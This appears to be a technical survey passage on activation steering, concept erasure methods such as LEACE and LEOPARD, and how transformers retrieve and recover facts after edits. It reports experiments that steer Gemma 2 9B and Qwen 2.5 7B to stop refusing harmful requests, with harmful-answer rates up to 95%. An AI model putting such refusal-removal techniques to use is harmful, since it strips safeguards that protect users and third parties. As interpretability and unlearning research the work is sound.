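Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which accounts for about 58% of the variance between combinations of dataset and layer. The correlation was 0.74 after controlling for either the layer or the dataset. Part of the correlation may come from the length of the vector, since a longer $s$ raises the ratio and also changes the activations more at each multiplier. An engineer can use the ratio to predict that a behaviour will be hard to steer, but not to predict which prompts will fail.

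### Why one vector can miss

Several explanations are possible, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest explanation is that a steering vector applies the same shift to every prompt, while the shift needed to produce the behaviour depends on the prompt. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and three prompts need a shift of $(2, 1)$ while a fourth needs $(-2, 1)$. The average shift is $(1, 1)$. Adding it brings the first three prompts closer to their targets, from a distance of 2.24 to 1, but moves the fourth further away, from 2.24 to 3. Braun considers this kind of difference between the required shifts the main cause of unreliable steering. There is also some direct evidence that a concept can occupy several regions of activation space. When Abdullaev and colleagues clustered the activations for harmful requests, the requests within each cluster were recognisably similar.

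A vector can also change features the engineer meant to leave alone. If the directions for cheerfulness and refusal have a cosine similarity of −0.3, adding 10 units of cheerfulness lowers the projection onto refusal by 3. This makes no visible difference when a user asks for a birthday message, but it might lead the model to comply with a harmful request. Braun cites a 2023 experiment in which steering towards positive sentiment made models refuse fewer harmful requests.

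Such entanglement can arise because the concepts' directions overlap or because the training prompts differed in more than one way. Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations by combining a known feature direction with random amounts of other features, then tried to recover the known direction from a difference in means. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the recovered direction matched the true one. The ratio's correlation was −0.33 with the number of other active features and about zero with the largest overlap between features. The ratio may therefore predict steerability because it is higher when the direction is well estimated. The simulation had no model to steer, so the claim that a better direction leads to better steering is an inference.

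A fixed steering strength can also be too weak for some prompts, because prompts start at different distances from the target answer. Suppose the logit difference $m$ is −1 on one prompt and −6 on another, and the vector raises both by 3, so only the first answer changes. Changing the second would take more than double the strength, which would push the first prompt much further than necessary. Braun found that the lengths of the activation differences had a similar relative spread in datasets where steering worked well and where it worked badly. Strength therefore probably does not explain why some datasets are harder to steer than others, though it could still explain failures on particular prompts.

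The right steering strength may vary within a single text, but most methods use the same strength at every position they edit. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a written instruction as a form of steering whose strength varies from token to token, and trains an activation edit with a separate strength at each position to imitate the instruction's effect.

Finally, a large edit can push activations outside the range that later layers received in training. Take a neuron that outputs $\max(0, x - 8)$, where $x$ is the stream's projection onto the steering direction. If $x$ always stayed between −3 and 3 during training, the neuron never fired, so training never adjusted what it writes into the stream. Adding 10 to $x$ moves one prompt from −3 to 7, where the neuron still outputs 0, but moves another from 1 to 11, where the neuron outputs 3 and writes something arbitrary into the stream.

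Results from Abdullaev and colleagues fit this explanation. They steered Gemma 2 9B to stop refusing harmful requests and measured its average score on five small general benchmarks. Adding a vector lowered the average from 71.1 to 51.4, while directional ablation, which only sets one projection to zero, lowered it to 69.9. Adding the vector also produced harmful answers to more of the requests (91% versus 80%), so some of the damage may be due to its stronger effect.

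### Choosing the edit for each input

If different prompts need different shifts, a program can keep several directions for one concept and choose between them while the model runs. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the outputs of selected attention heads. For each head, it sorts the activations that show a concept into two to six clusters, and those that don't into the same number. It then pairs clusters across the two sets so that the directions from one set to the other are as similar as possible. One version steers along the direction of the cluster nearest to the current activation.

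IDEEA was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, because a model that always replies "I don't know" is truthful but uninformative. Across six models, IDEEA improved this score by 9.9% on average, and by up to 23.5%, compared with the best method that treats all inputs alike.

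Abdullaev and colleagues blend the directions instead of picking one. If $a_i$ are the centres of the clusters without the target behaviour and $b_j$ the centres of those with it, the edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(h)\,(b_j - a_i)$$

The weights $w_{ij}(h)$ add up to 1. A weight is large when $h$ is close to $a_i$ and optimal transport has matched $a_i$ strongly with $b_j$.

The matching matters because several badly matched directions can work worse than one. On Qwen 2.5 7B, adding a single vector produced harmful answers to 91% of the test requests. Matching five clusters by optimal transport raised this to 95%, but matching each cluster to its nearest neighbour gave 77%, and matching all clusters equally gave 42%.

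A test on toxic language compared the blended directions with Linear-AcT, which learns one affine map from toxic to neutral activations. A classifier labelled 3.4% of Qwen 2.5 7B's continuations as toxic without steering, 1.8% with Linear-AcT and 1.0% with the blended directions. The model's MMLU score fell slightly, from 74.3 to 73.7 with Linear-AcT and 73.4 with the blended directions. The method also works on image generators. When 44 people compared pairs of images, they preferred the blended directions to Linear-AcT 79% of the time for a sketch style and 54% of the time for a cyberpunk style.

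The best layer can also depend on the prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) suggest that praise for a film may involve concepts such as acting, while praise for a restaurant involves flavour, and that a model may represent these at different layers. On 13 of Tan and colleagues' datasets, with the same two models, steering each prompt at its own best layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These figures are upper limits, because finding the best layer required knowing the target answer, and picking the highest of 32 or 40 results would raise the average even if the differences were noise. But a small network that predicted the layer from the prompt alone also did better than a fixed layer.

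### What a better single vector could fix

Collecting more training prompts is unlikely to help much. Braun found that for most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one built from 500. Vectors built from different styles of training prompt, such as those with added instructions or worked examples, had similarities as low as 0.07. But no style was clearly better than the rest, and with each one, steering moved 29% to 43% of test prompts the wrong way.

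A vector other than the average can sometimes do better. In the example with four prompts, adding $(0, 1)$ brings all four closer to their targets, from 2.24 to 2. In a real model, let $g_i$ be the gradient of prompt $i$'s logit difference with respect to the stream at the edited layer. A small edit $a v$ changes that logit difference by about $a\, g_i \cdot v$, so a vector that helps every prompt must satisfy $g_i \cdot v > 0$ for all of them. No such vector exists if the gradients cancel, meaning that there are positive weights $c_i$ with

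$$\sum_i c_i\, g_i = 0$$

because then $\sum_i c_i\,(g_i \cdot v) = 0$ for any $v$, and the effects cannot all be positive. Two prompts with opposite gradients are the simplest case. With a few hundred training prompts and thousands of dimensions, a vector that helps all the training prompts will usually exist, but it may fit their accidental features and fail on new ones.

A better direction could also leave out features that differed between the training sets only by chance. But it cannot help both of two prompts with opposite gradients, or give every prompt the strength it needs. For that, the edit's direction, strength or layer has to depend on the input, or a gate has to turn steering on or off for each input, as in some unlearning methods. However, choosing the direction by input does not protect the model's other abilities. In the Gemma 2 9B test, the average benchmark score was 52.3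 with Abdullaev and colleagues' blended directions, hardly better than the 51.4 with a single added vector.

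## What information is left after a direction is projected out?

Directional ablation discards only one number at each position, so the concept may still be readable from the rest of the activation. Researchers who study concept erasure look for edits that prevent anyone from recovering a chosen concept from a representation while changing the rest as little as possible. Most tests of these edits remove a person's gender or race from representations of text or images, but the mathematics applies to any direction in the residual stream.

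### When linear probes fail

Let $h$ be a representation, and let the label $c$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. A linear probe predicts $c$ from $w \cdot h + b$. The representation has linear guardedness if no choice of $w$ and $b$ does better than the best constant guess under any convex loss. Most linear probes minimise one of two convex losses in training, the squared error or the logistic loss.

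*LEACE* (2023) proves that a representation has this property exactly when each of its entries has zero covariance with the label. For a label with two values,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, c) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $p$ is the share of examples with the concept, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean representations with and without it. Zero covariance therefore means that the two means are equal.

If all classes have the same mean, no linear probe can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, replacing a probe's outputs within each class by their average cannot raise the loss. For a linear probe, that average is the output at the class mean, so equal means give every example the same output. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to a constant guess lowers the logistic loss.

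Projecting out the difference in means, $d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, makes the two means equal, so no linear probe can then beat a constant guess on the data used to compute them. The means may still differ on other prompts or at another layer.

Projecting out a probe's weights does not have the same effect. In the earlier example with two entries, the difference in means was $(1, 0)$ and the best probe pointed along $(1, -0.8)$. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves a difference in means of about $(0.39, 0.49)$, which is 62% as long as the original, so a new probe can still detect the concept.

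Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe, projects out its weights, and repeats. *LEACE* describes a test on BERT, an older language model, with 18 parts of speech as the concept. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a probe still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The paper's own method removed all the linear information by removing 17 dimensions. The number of directions that INLP removes is also a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) explains that an invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information and every linear score but changes the angles between directions.

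### How LEACE makes a smaller edit

Plain projection of a difference in means has two shortcomings. It equalises only two classes, whereas a concept with $k$ values can have $k - 1$ independent differences between its class means. It also often changes the representation more than necessary. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, handles any number of classes and makes the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, of any affine map that achieves linear guardedness. Its formula is

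$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The computation has five steps:

1. Centre the representation by subtracting $\mu$.
2. Whiten it by multiplying by $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$ and the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse. Every direction in which the data vary now has variance 1, and different directions are uncorrelated.
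3. Project the result with $P$ onto the directions that correlate with the label in these new coordinates.
4. Unwhiten this part by multiplying by $W^{+}$, which returns it to the original coordinates.
5. Subtract it from $h$.

Centring keeps the average representation unchanged. Directional ablation doesn't centre, so if the stream's average projection onto the direction is 5, ablation moves the average by 5 units.

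For a concept with two values and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\, d$$

LEACE moves $h$ along $d$, the difference in means. The fraction sets how far $h$ moves by measuring the concept along $\Sigma^{-1} d$, which is the direction of the Fisher discriminant and the best direction for probing.

*LEACE* gives an example with four equally likely points. The points $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 0)$ have the concept, and $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, -2)$ do not. The class means are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so plain projection sets the second entry to zero. The second entry equals the first entry plus $1$ when the concept is present, and the first entry plus $-1$ when it is absent. LEACE subtracts only the added $1$ or $-1$, which leaves $(1, 1)$ twice and $(-1, -1)$ twice. Neither result contains any information about the concept,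 but the mean squared distance from the original points is 2 for plain projection and 1 for LEACE.

The difference can be large in a language model. In another test from the same paper, researchers removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, fitting the edits one layer at a time because each edit changes what later layers receive. The model's prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte both without an edit and with random directions removed. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with a plain projection that removed all the class differences. Predicting tokens from their frequency alone would have given 2.90. Both edits removed the same linear information, so the extra damage from plain projection probably came from losing other features.

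LEACE can make some vectors longer, which plain projection never does. At certain layers of some models, the activations grew until the computation failed. Blending LEACE with plain projection fixed this while preserving linear guardedness.

### What a nonlinear probe can still find

Suppose class 0 consists of the points $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, class 1 consists of $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, and all four are equally likely. The class means are $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, so the difference in means lies along the first coordinate.

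| Class | Original point | Left after removing the first coordinate | Size of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | (1, −2) | −2 | 2 |

Both classes now have a mean of 0, and a linear probe trained with the logistic loss gives every point a probability of 0.5. But the absolute value of the remaining coordinate still identifies the class. The four points still have different values, so the projection has removed no information. LEACE leaves the same second coordinate, because the two coordinates are uncorrelated.

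Even a linear rule can do better than chance here. Predicting class 1 whenever the remaining number is above 1.5 classifies three of the four points correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses, not accuracy.

A later feed-forward block could make the class linearly readable again. One neuron computes $\max(0, x)$ from the remaining number $x$, another computes $\max(0, -x)$, and their sum is $|x|$. If the block adds $|x| - 1.5$ to the empty first coordinate, class 0 gets −0.5 and class 1 gets 0.5.

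*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar result in DINOv2, an image model. Researchers used LEACE at layer 9 to remove information about an image's background, with all the model's weights trainable. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At layer 9, the original linear probe scored 0.44 and a newly trained one 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Both kinds of linear probe worked again within two layers. *LEACE* had left open whether training would get around a linear constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly, and the model in this experiment ended up with a nonlinear encoding.

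*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an even faster recovery, for a measure of how far an object extends across the sky. Applying LEACE to the residual stream after an early block reduced a linear probe's $R^2$ for this measure from 0.903 to about zero, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is a constant guess. After one more attention step, a probe could predict the measure almost as well as without the edit. However, LEACE's guarantee covered only the average over token positions. Individual positions may have kept linear information that attention then recombined, so the recovery need not have involved a nonlinear code.

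A linear probe at chance therefore doesn't rule out that the next layer can use the concept.

### When two features share a direction

Erasure can also remove too much. If two features have overlapping directions, projecting one out damages the other. Samanta and colleagues work out the minimum cost. Let $u$ and $v$ be unit vectors for features A and B, with cosine similarity $\rho$. Projecting out $v$ leaves $u$ with length

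$$\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

With a cosine of 0.8, 0.6 of A's length remains.

A linear map that isn't an orthogonal projection can remove B and leave A intact, but it has to amplify something else. Take $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. The map must send $v$ to zero and $u$ to itself. Since $u = 0.8v + 0.6s$ with $s = (0, 1)$, it must send $s$ to

$$\frac{u}{0.6} = (1.33, 1)$$

which has length 1.67. In general, such a map must stretch some input by a factor of at least

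$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

The factor is 1.67 at a cosine of 0.8 and about 7.1 at 0.99, and noise in the stretched direction grows by the same factor. If the features point in exactly opposite directions, then $u = -v$, so a linear map that sends $v$ to zero also sends $u$ to zero.

Samanta et al. compared edits in 30 of their small autoencoders in which A and B had opposite directions. Each network compressed 16 features into four numbers.

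| Edit | AUROC for detecting B in the output | Mean squared error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train the output for B towards zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Projection and LEACE silenced B but more than doubled the error for A. Training the output layer silenced B without harming A, which was possible because that layer was nonlinear. This training left the four compressed numbers unchanged.

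### Why one restored bias can bring a feature back

In these networks, the output for B is $\max(0, s + b)$, where $s$ is a weighted sum of the compressed numbers and $b$ is the bias. After suppression, $s + b$ was below zero for nearly all inputs, so the output was zero. But B still raised $s$ in all 100 networks of the main experiment. Restoring the old bias moved $s + b$ back above zero for some inputs, which is why AUROC partly recovered, to 0.815. The restored output detected 35.5% of inputs with B at a threshold that gave false alarms on about 1% of inputs without it.

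A larger output does not by itself show that knowledge was recovered. Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the output with the absolute value of $s + b$, which made it larger. But feature A lowers $s$, so the outputs were highest when A was present without B, and AUROC fell to 0.159, far below chance. A test for recovered knowledge therefore also needs inputs on which the knowledge should not appear.

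The result changed when training could also adjust the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the input. In a separate set of 30 networks, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.820 with a fixed encoder but 0.501 with a trainable one. With the trainable encoder, B's contribution to the compressed numbers shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, and a linear probe's score on these numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Some information about B survived, because a more flexible probe made of decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. That information was weak and easy to disrupt, since adding a little noise to the compressed numbers lowered the score to 0.502.

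B's own penalty was not needed for this shrinkage. When Samanta et al. trained only the other 15 outputs, the length of B's contribution still fell to 0.0025. When they did the same with B set to zero in every input, the length stayed at exactly 0.2. They explain this with a formula for the reconstruction error of the other outputs. If $v$ is now B's contribution, with its full length, then under simplifying assumptions

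$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, v^\top H v$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of B, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. B's contribution disturbs these outputs without helping to predict them, so training shrinks it. Any part of $v$ that the other outputs don't respond to stays as it was.

This argument requires B to be independent of the other features. If B is correlated with them, it may help predict them, and training can preserve part of B. Facts in a language model are often related, so training on a retain set may not weaken a forgotten fact as thoroughly as it weakened B.

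The results also depended on the architecture. With an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. When GELU, a smooth function, replaced the hard cutoff at zero, suppression made the output about 19 times smaller, but its AUROC stayed at 0.851.

### The least that perfect erasure must cost

Perfect erasure means that the edited representation $h'$ and the concept $c$ have zero mutual information, $I(h'; c) = 0$, so no probe of any kind can detect the concept. Replacing every representation with the same vector achieves this but also removes all other information.

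*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what an edit can keep. If the edit sees only $h$ and erases $c$ perfectly, then

$$I(h'; h) \le H(h \mid c)$$

where $H(h \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about $h$ that remains for someone who knows $c$. In the earlier example with four points, identifying a point takes 2 bits. Once the class is known, it takes 1 bit, so a perfect eraser can keep at most 1 bit. Keeping only the sign of the second coordinate reaches this limit. Each class has one point with a positive sign and one with a negative sign, so the sign gives no information about the class.

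Under this limit, perfectly erasing a two-valued concept that the representation fully determines need not remove more than 1 bit of information. It is hard to find an edit that comes close to this limit. The paper assumes finitely many possible representations, none of which occurs in two classes. It argues that an edit can reach the limit only if the classes have equally many representations and their probabilities match one to one. The edit then sends matching representations to the same output. If the probabilities don't match, perfect erasure is still possible, but it loses more information.

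The limit also doesn't measure whether the model can use what remains. When all representations are equally likely, any one-to-one pairing between the classes reaches the limit, including a random one. A random pairing preserves information in the formal sense but would scramble the geometry that later layers rely on.

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept while preserving the rest of the representation's information, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and removing it might be as hard as breaking the encryption.

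### Nonlinear erasers and what they remove

Practical nonlinear erasers are meant to make the whole distribution of representations the same in every class, not just the mean. LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), does this with an orthogonal projection. It measures the distance between the class distributions after projection and adjusts the projection to reduce that distance. The cascaded version first removes the linear information with a form of LEACE. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

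They tested it on BERT representations of short biographies, aiming to hide a person's gender while keeping their profession readable. They also ran two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, and used nonlinear probes throughout.

| Method | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
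| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Chance level | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Hiding gender from nonlinear probes lowered accuracy at predicting professions by 14 to 29 percentage points. In a similar test, LEACE lowered accuracy by only two points, from 79.3% to 77.3%, but it hid gender only from linear probes.

Accuracy on the main task fell much less when the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets and the concept to remove was the writer's dialect, a proxy for race. FaRM reduced accuracy for dialect from 88.0% to 53.7% and accuracy for sentiment from 75.8% to 73.9%. The tweets were balanced for dialect and sentiment, whereas gender and profession are correlated in the biographies. This may explain part of the difference, since hiding gender also means hiding any information about profession that could be used to predict it.

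A newer method preserves more of the other information in the biographies. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to turn $h$ into a new vector $z$, and a decoder to reconstruct $h$ from $z$ and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, $z$ doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty pushes $z$ towards independence from the label. They prove that $z$ keeps as much information as any perfect eraser can if the reconstruction is perfect and $z$ is fully independent of the concept.

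On the biographies, the method gave a better balance between hiding gender and keeping the profession readable than every other method tested, including one that used the profession labels in training. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, and it doesn't guarantee that training on finite data reaches the ideal. The method is also difficult to use inside a language model, because the next layer takes $h$ as input, not $z$, and turning $z$ back into $h$ requires a value for the concept.

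### Leakage within subgroups

A probe can fail on a whole population and still succeed within parts of it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. Chest tubes are used to treat collapsed lungs, so the two often occur together.

Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one. A representation is a single number, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.8 with a tube and 0.2 without, so a linear probe can use it to predict whether a patient has a tube. Subtracting 0.6 for every patient with a tube makes the averages equal, but it also creates a difference between patients with the same diagnosis. Among those with a collapsed lung, the number is now 0.4 with a tube and 1 without.

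He and colleagues prove that something like this is unavoidable. Let $t$ be the diagnosis, $q$ the share of patients with a collapsed lung, $m_t$ the mean representation for diagnosis $t$, and $\rho_t$ the share of those patients who have a tube. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Cov}(h, c) = {} & (1-q)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, c \mid t=0) + q\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, c \mid t=1) \\ & + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(m_1 - m_0)\end{aligned}$$

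Linear erasure sets the left side to zero. If tubes are more common with one diagnosis and the mean representations still differ between diagnoses, the last term is not zero, so at least one of the covariances within a diagnosis must be non-zero to cancel it. An eraser can remove the linear signal for the tube in the whole population or within each diagnosis, but it can do both only if it also removes the linear signal for the diagnosis.

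After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new patients, a probe that was also given the diagnosis reached an average AUROC of 0.771 within the two diagnosis groups, down from 0.870 before erasure. LEACE also lowered a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. TC-LEACE, a version that equalises the means within each diagnosis, kept the collapsed-lung AUROC at 0.865. Like LEACE, it did not stop nonlinear probes, and the tube remained detectable within the diagnosis groups at an AUROC of 0.767.

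A concept can be perfectly erased over the whole population and still be recoverable within each task class. Suppose the concept and the task label are independent coin flips, and the edited representation records only whether they match. The representation on its own contains no information about the concept, but combined with the task label it reveals the concept exactly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found that low linear leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage within task classes.

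The same could happen in a language model if an engineer removed a direction for hazardous biology. A probe trained on all topics might fail to separate hazardous questions from harmless ones, while a probe trained only on biology questions could still do it. An evaluation would need to test for the concept within related topics as well as across all topics.

A test for remaining information would also need new data. He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser but 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces, because class means computed from a sample are only estimates. Nonlinear probes scored 0.863 to 0.903 on the new faces.

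## Where else in the model does the information survive?

Even completely erasing a fact from the residual stream at one layer would affect only a small part of the model. A transformer retrieves a fact in several steps, at different layers and token positions, and the steps the edit misses may still supply the answer.

### How a model retrieves a fact

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which a model should continue with "Seattle". Feed-forward blocks seem to do much of the lookup. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that such a block has almost the same form as a memory that matches an input to stored keys. Without biases, its output is

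$$m(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the block's input, $f$ is a nonlinear function such as $\max(0, \cdot)$, and each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The keys and values are weights. When the input matches a key well, the neuron adds a large multiple of its value to the stream. The paper conjectures that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens that usually follow that pattern.

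In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. They save the activations from a normal run, then run the model again with noise added to the subject's embeddings, so that it usually no longer gives the answer. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

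Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token.

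*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this movement in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The researchers used the logit lens to list the 50 most likely tokens at the subject's last position, and measured what share were related to the subject. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL lowered this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. When they blocked the prompt's last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the facts, at least one attention block's output at the last token had the model's final answer as its top token.

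Facts may also be stored partly in attention weights. Just before an attention head extracted the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the logit lens at the subject's position, so the heads did more than pass on a finished answer. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, some head's weights mapped a token of the subject to the answer.

Where the lookup happens also depends on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models relied mostly on early feed-forward blocks, but in Qwen models, and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention blocks contributed more. The evidence for Qwen is mixed, because replacing the outputs of those attention blocks with noisy ones had little effect. The attention result held up only when they zeroed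 the outputs of five consecutive layers.

### Why finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit the weights. Their method, ROME, changes the output matrix $W$ of one feed-forward block. Let $k_*$ be the neuron activations that the subject produces in this block, and $v_*$ an output that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris". The edited matrix is

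$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

where $C$ is estimated from the neuron activations that ordinary text produces. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, and the matrix $C$ keeps the change small for other inputs. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

This success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, comparing the tracing effect at each layer with how well ROME worked there for each fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, even where tracing found little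 sign of the fact.

Hase and colleagues also tried to erase facts, by training the model to give the right answer a lower probability. Across five editing tasks, including erasure, and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. They suggested that an edit at one layer can override information the model builds up at others.

If this is right, an edit can stop a model from giving an answer without changing the weights that stored it. The experiments used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters. Tracing measures where activations carry a fact, and the weights may store it elsewhere, so the result does not show that tracing is wrong about the activations.

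### What an edit at one layer leaves in place

Suppose a program ablates a direction for "Seattle" at layer 30, at the last token of the prompt. The weights and everything the model computed in earlier layers stay the same.

The streams at other token positions also stay the same at layer 30. A head in a later layer adds this vector at the last position, $T$:

$$\sum_j A_{Tj}\, M h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the normalised stream at position $j$, $A_{Tj}$ is how strongly position $T$ attends to it, and $M$ is a matrix of the head's weights. The edit changes $h_T$, which can change the attention $A_{Tj}$. But if the head still attends to "Space Needle", it can read the unedited stream there and write "Seattle" at the last position again. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that the answer was the top token in the output of an average of 2.15 attention blocks per fact. An edit between two such blocks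 would remove only what the earlier block wrote.

Even if the program ablates the direction at every layer and position, the stream at the subject's position may still encode the city along other directions, which a later block could use to raise the score of "Seattle".

The model can also recover the information as it generates more text. Each new token starts with a fresh embedding, passes through all the layers, and can attend to the prompt. If the program edits only the last token of the prompt, it doesn't directly edit the streams at new positions, and the early layers at those positions still attend to the unedited prompt.

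### How models compensate for missing components

Researchers have repeatedly found that when they ablate one component, later components change their outputs and partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one attention or feed-forward layer by replacing its output at the last token with its output from another prompt.

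For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own contribution adds to the answer's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers recompute their outputs. If a layer directly adds 1 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3, later layers have made up for the other 0.7.

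In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer after the 13th, so the compensation was incomplete on average. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout cannot be the cause.

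Ablating a whole layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of training data for Pythia-1B. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

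Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Some tokens showed almost none. For others, the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

A backup component can be hard to find in advance because it may do little while the main component works. An engineer who looks for the components behind a fact by ablating them one at a time could miss it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablates the main components and then measures which others have become more important. It reports that this method recovered the known backup heads in a well-studied GPT-2 task, and also tests it on eight other models.

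### Compensation without a second copy

A logit can recover even if no other component supplies the missing information. Part of the reason is normalisation, which scales up what remains when an ablation shortens the stream. If the factor that the model divides the stream by changes from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

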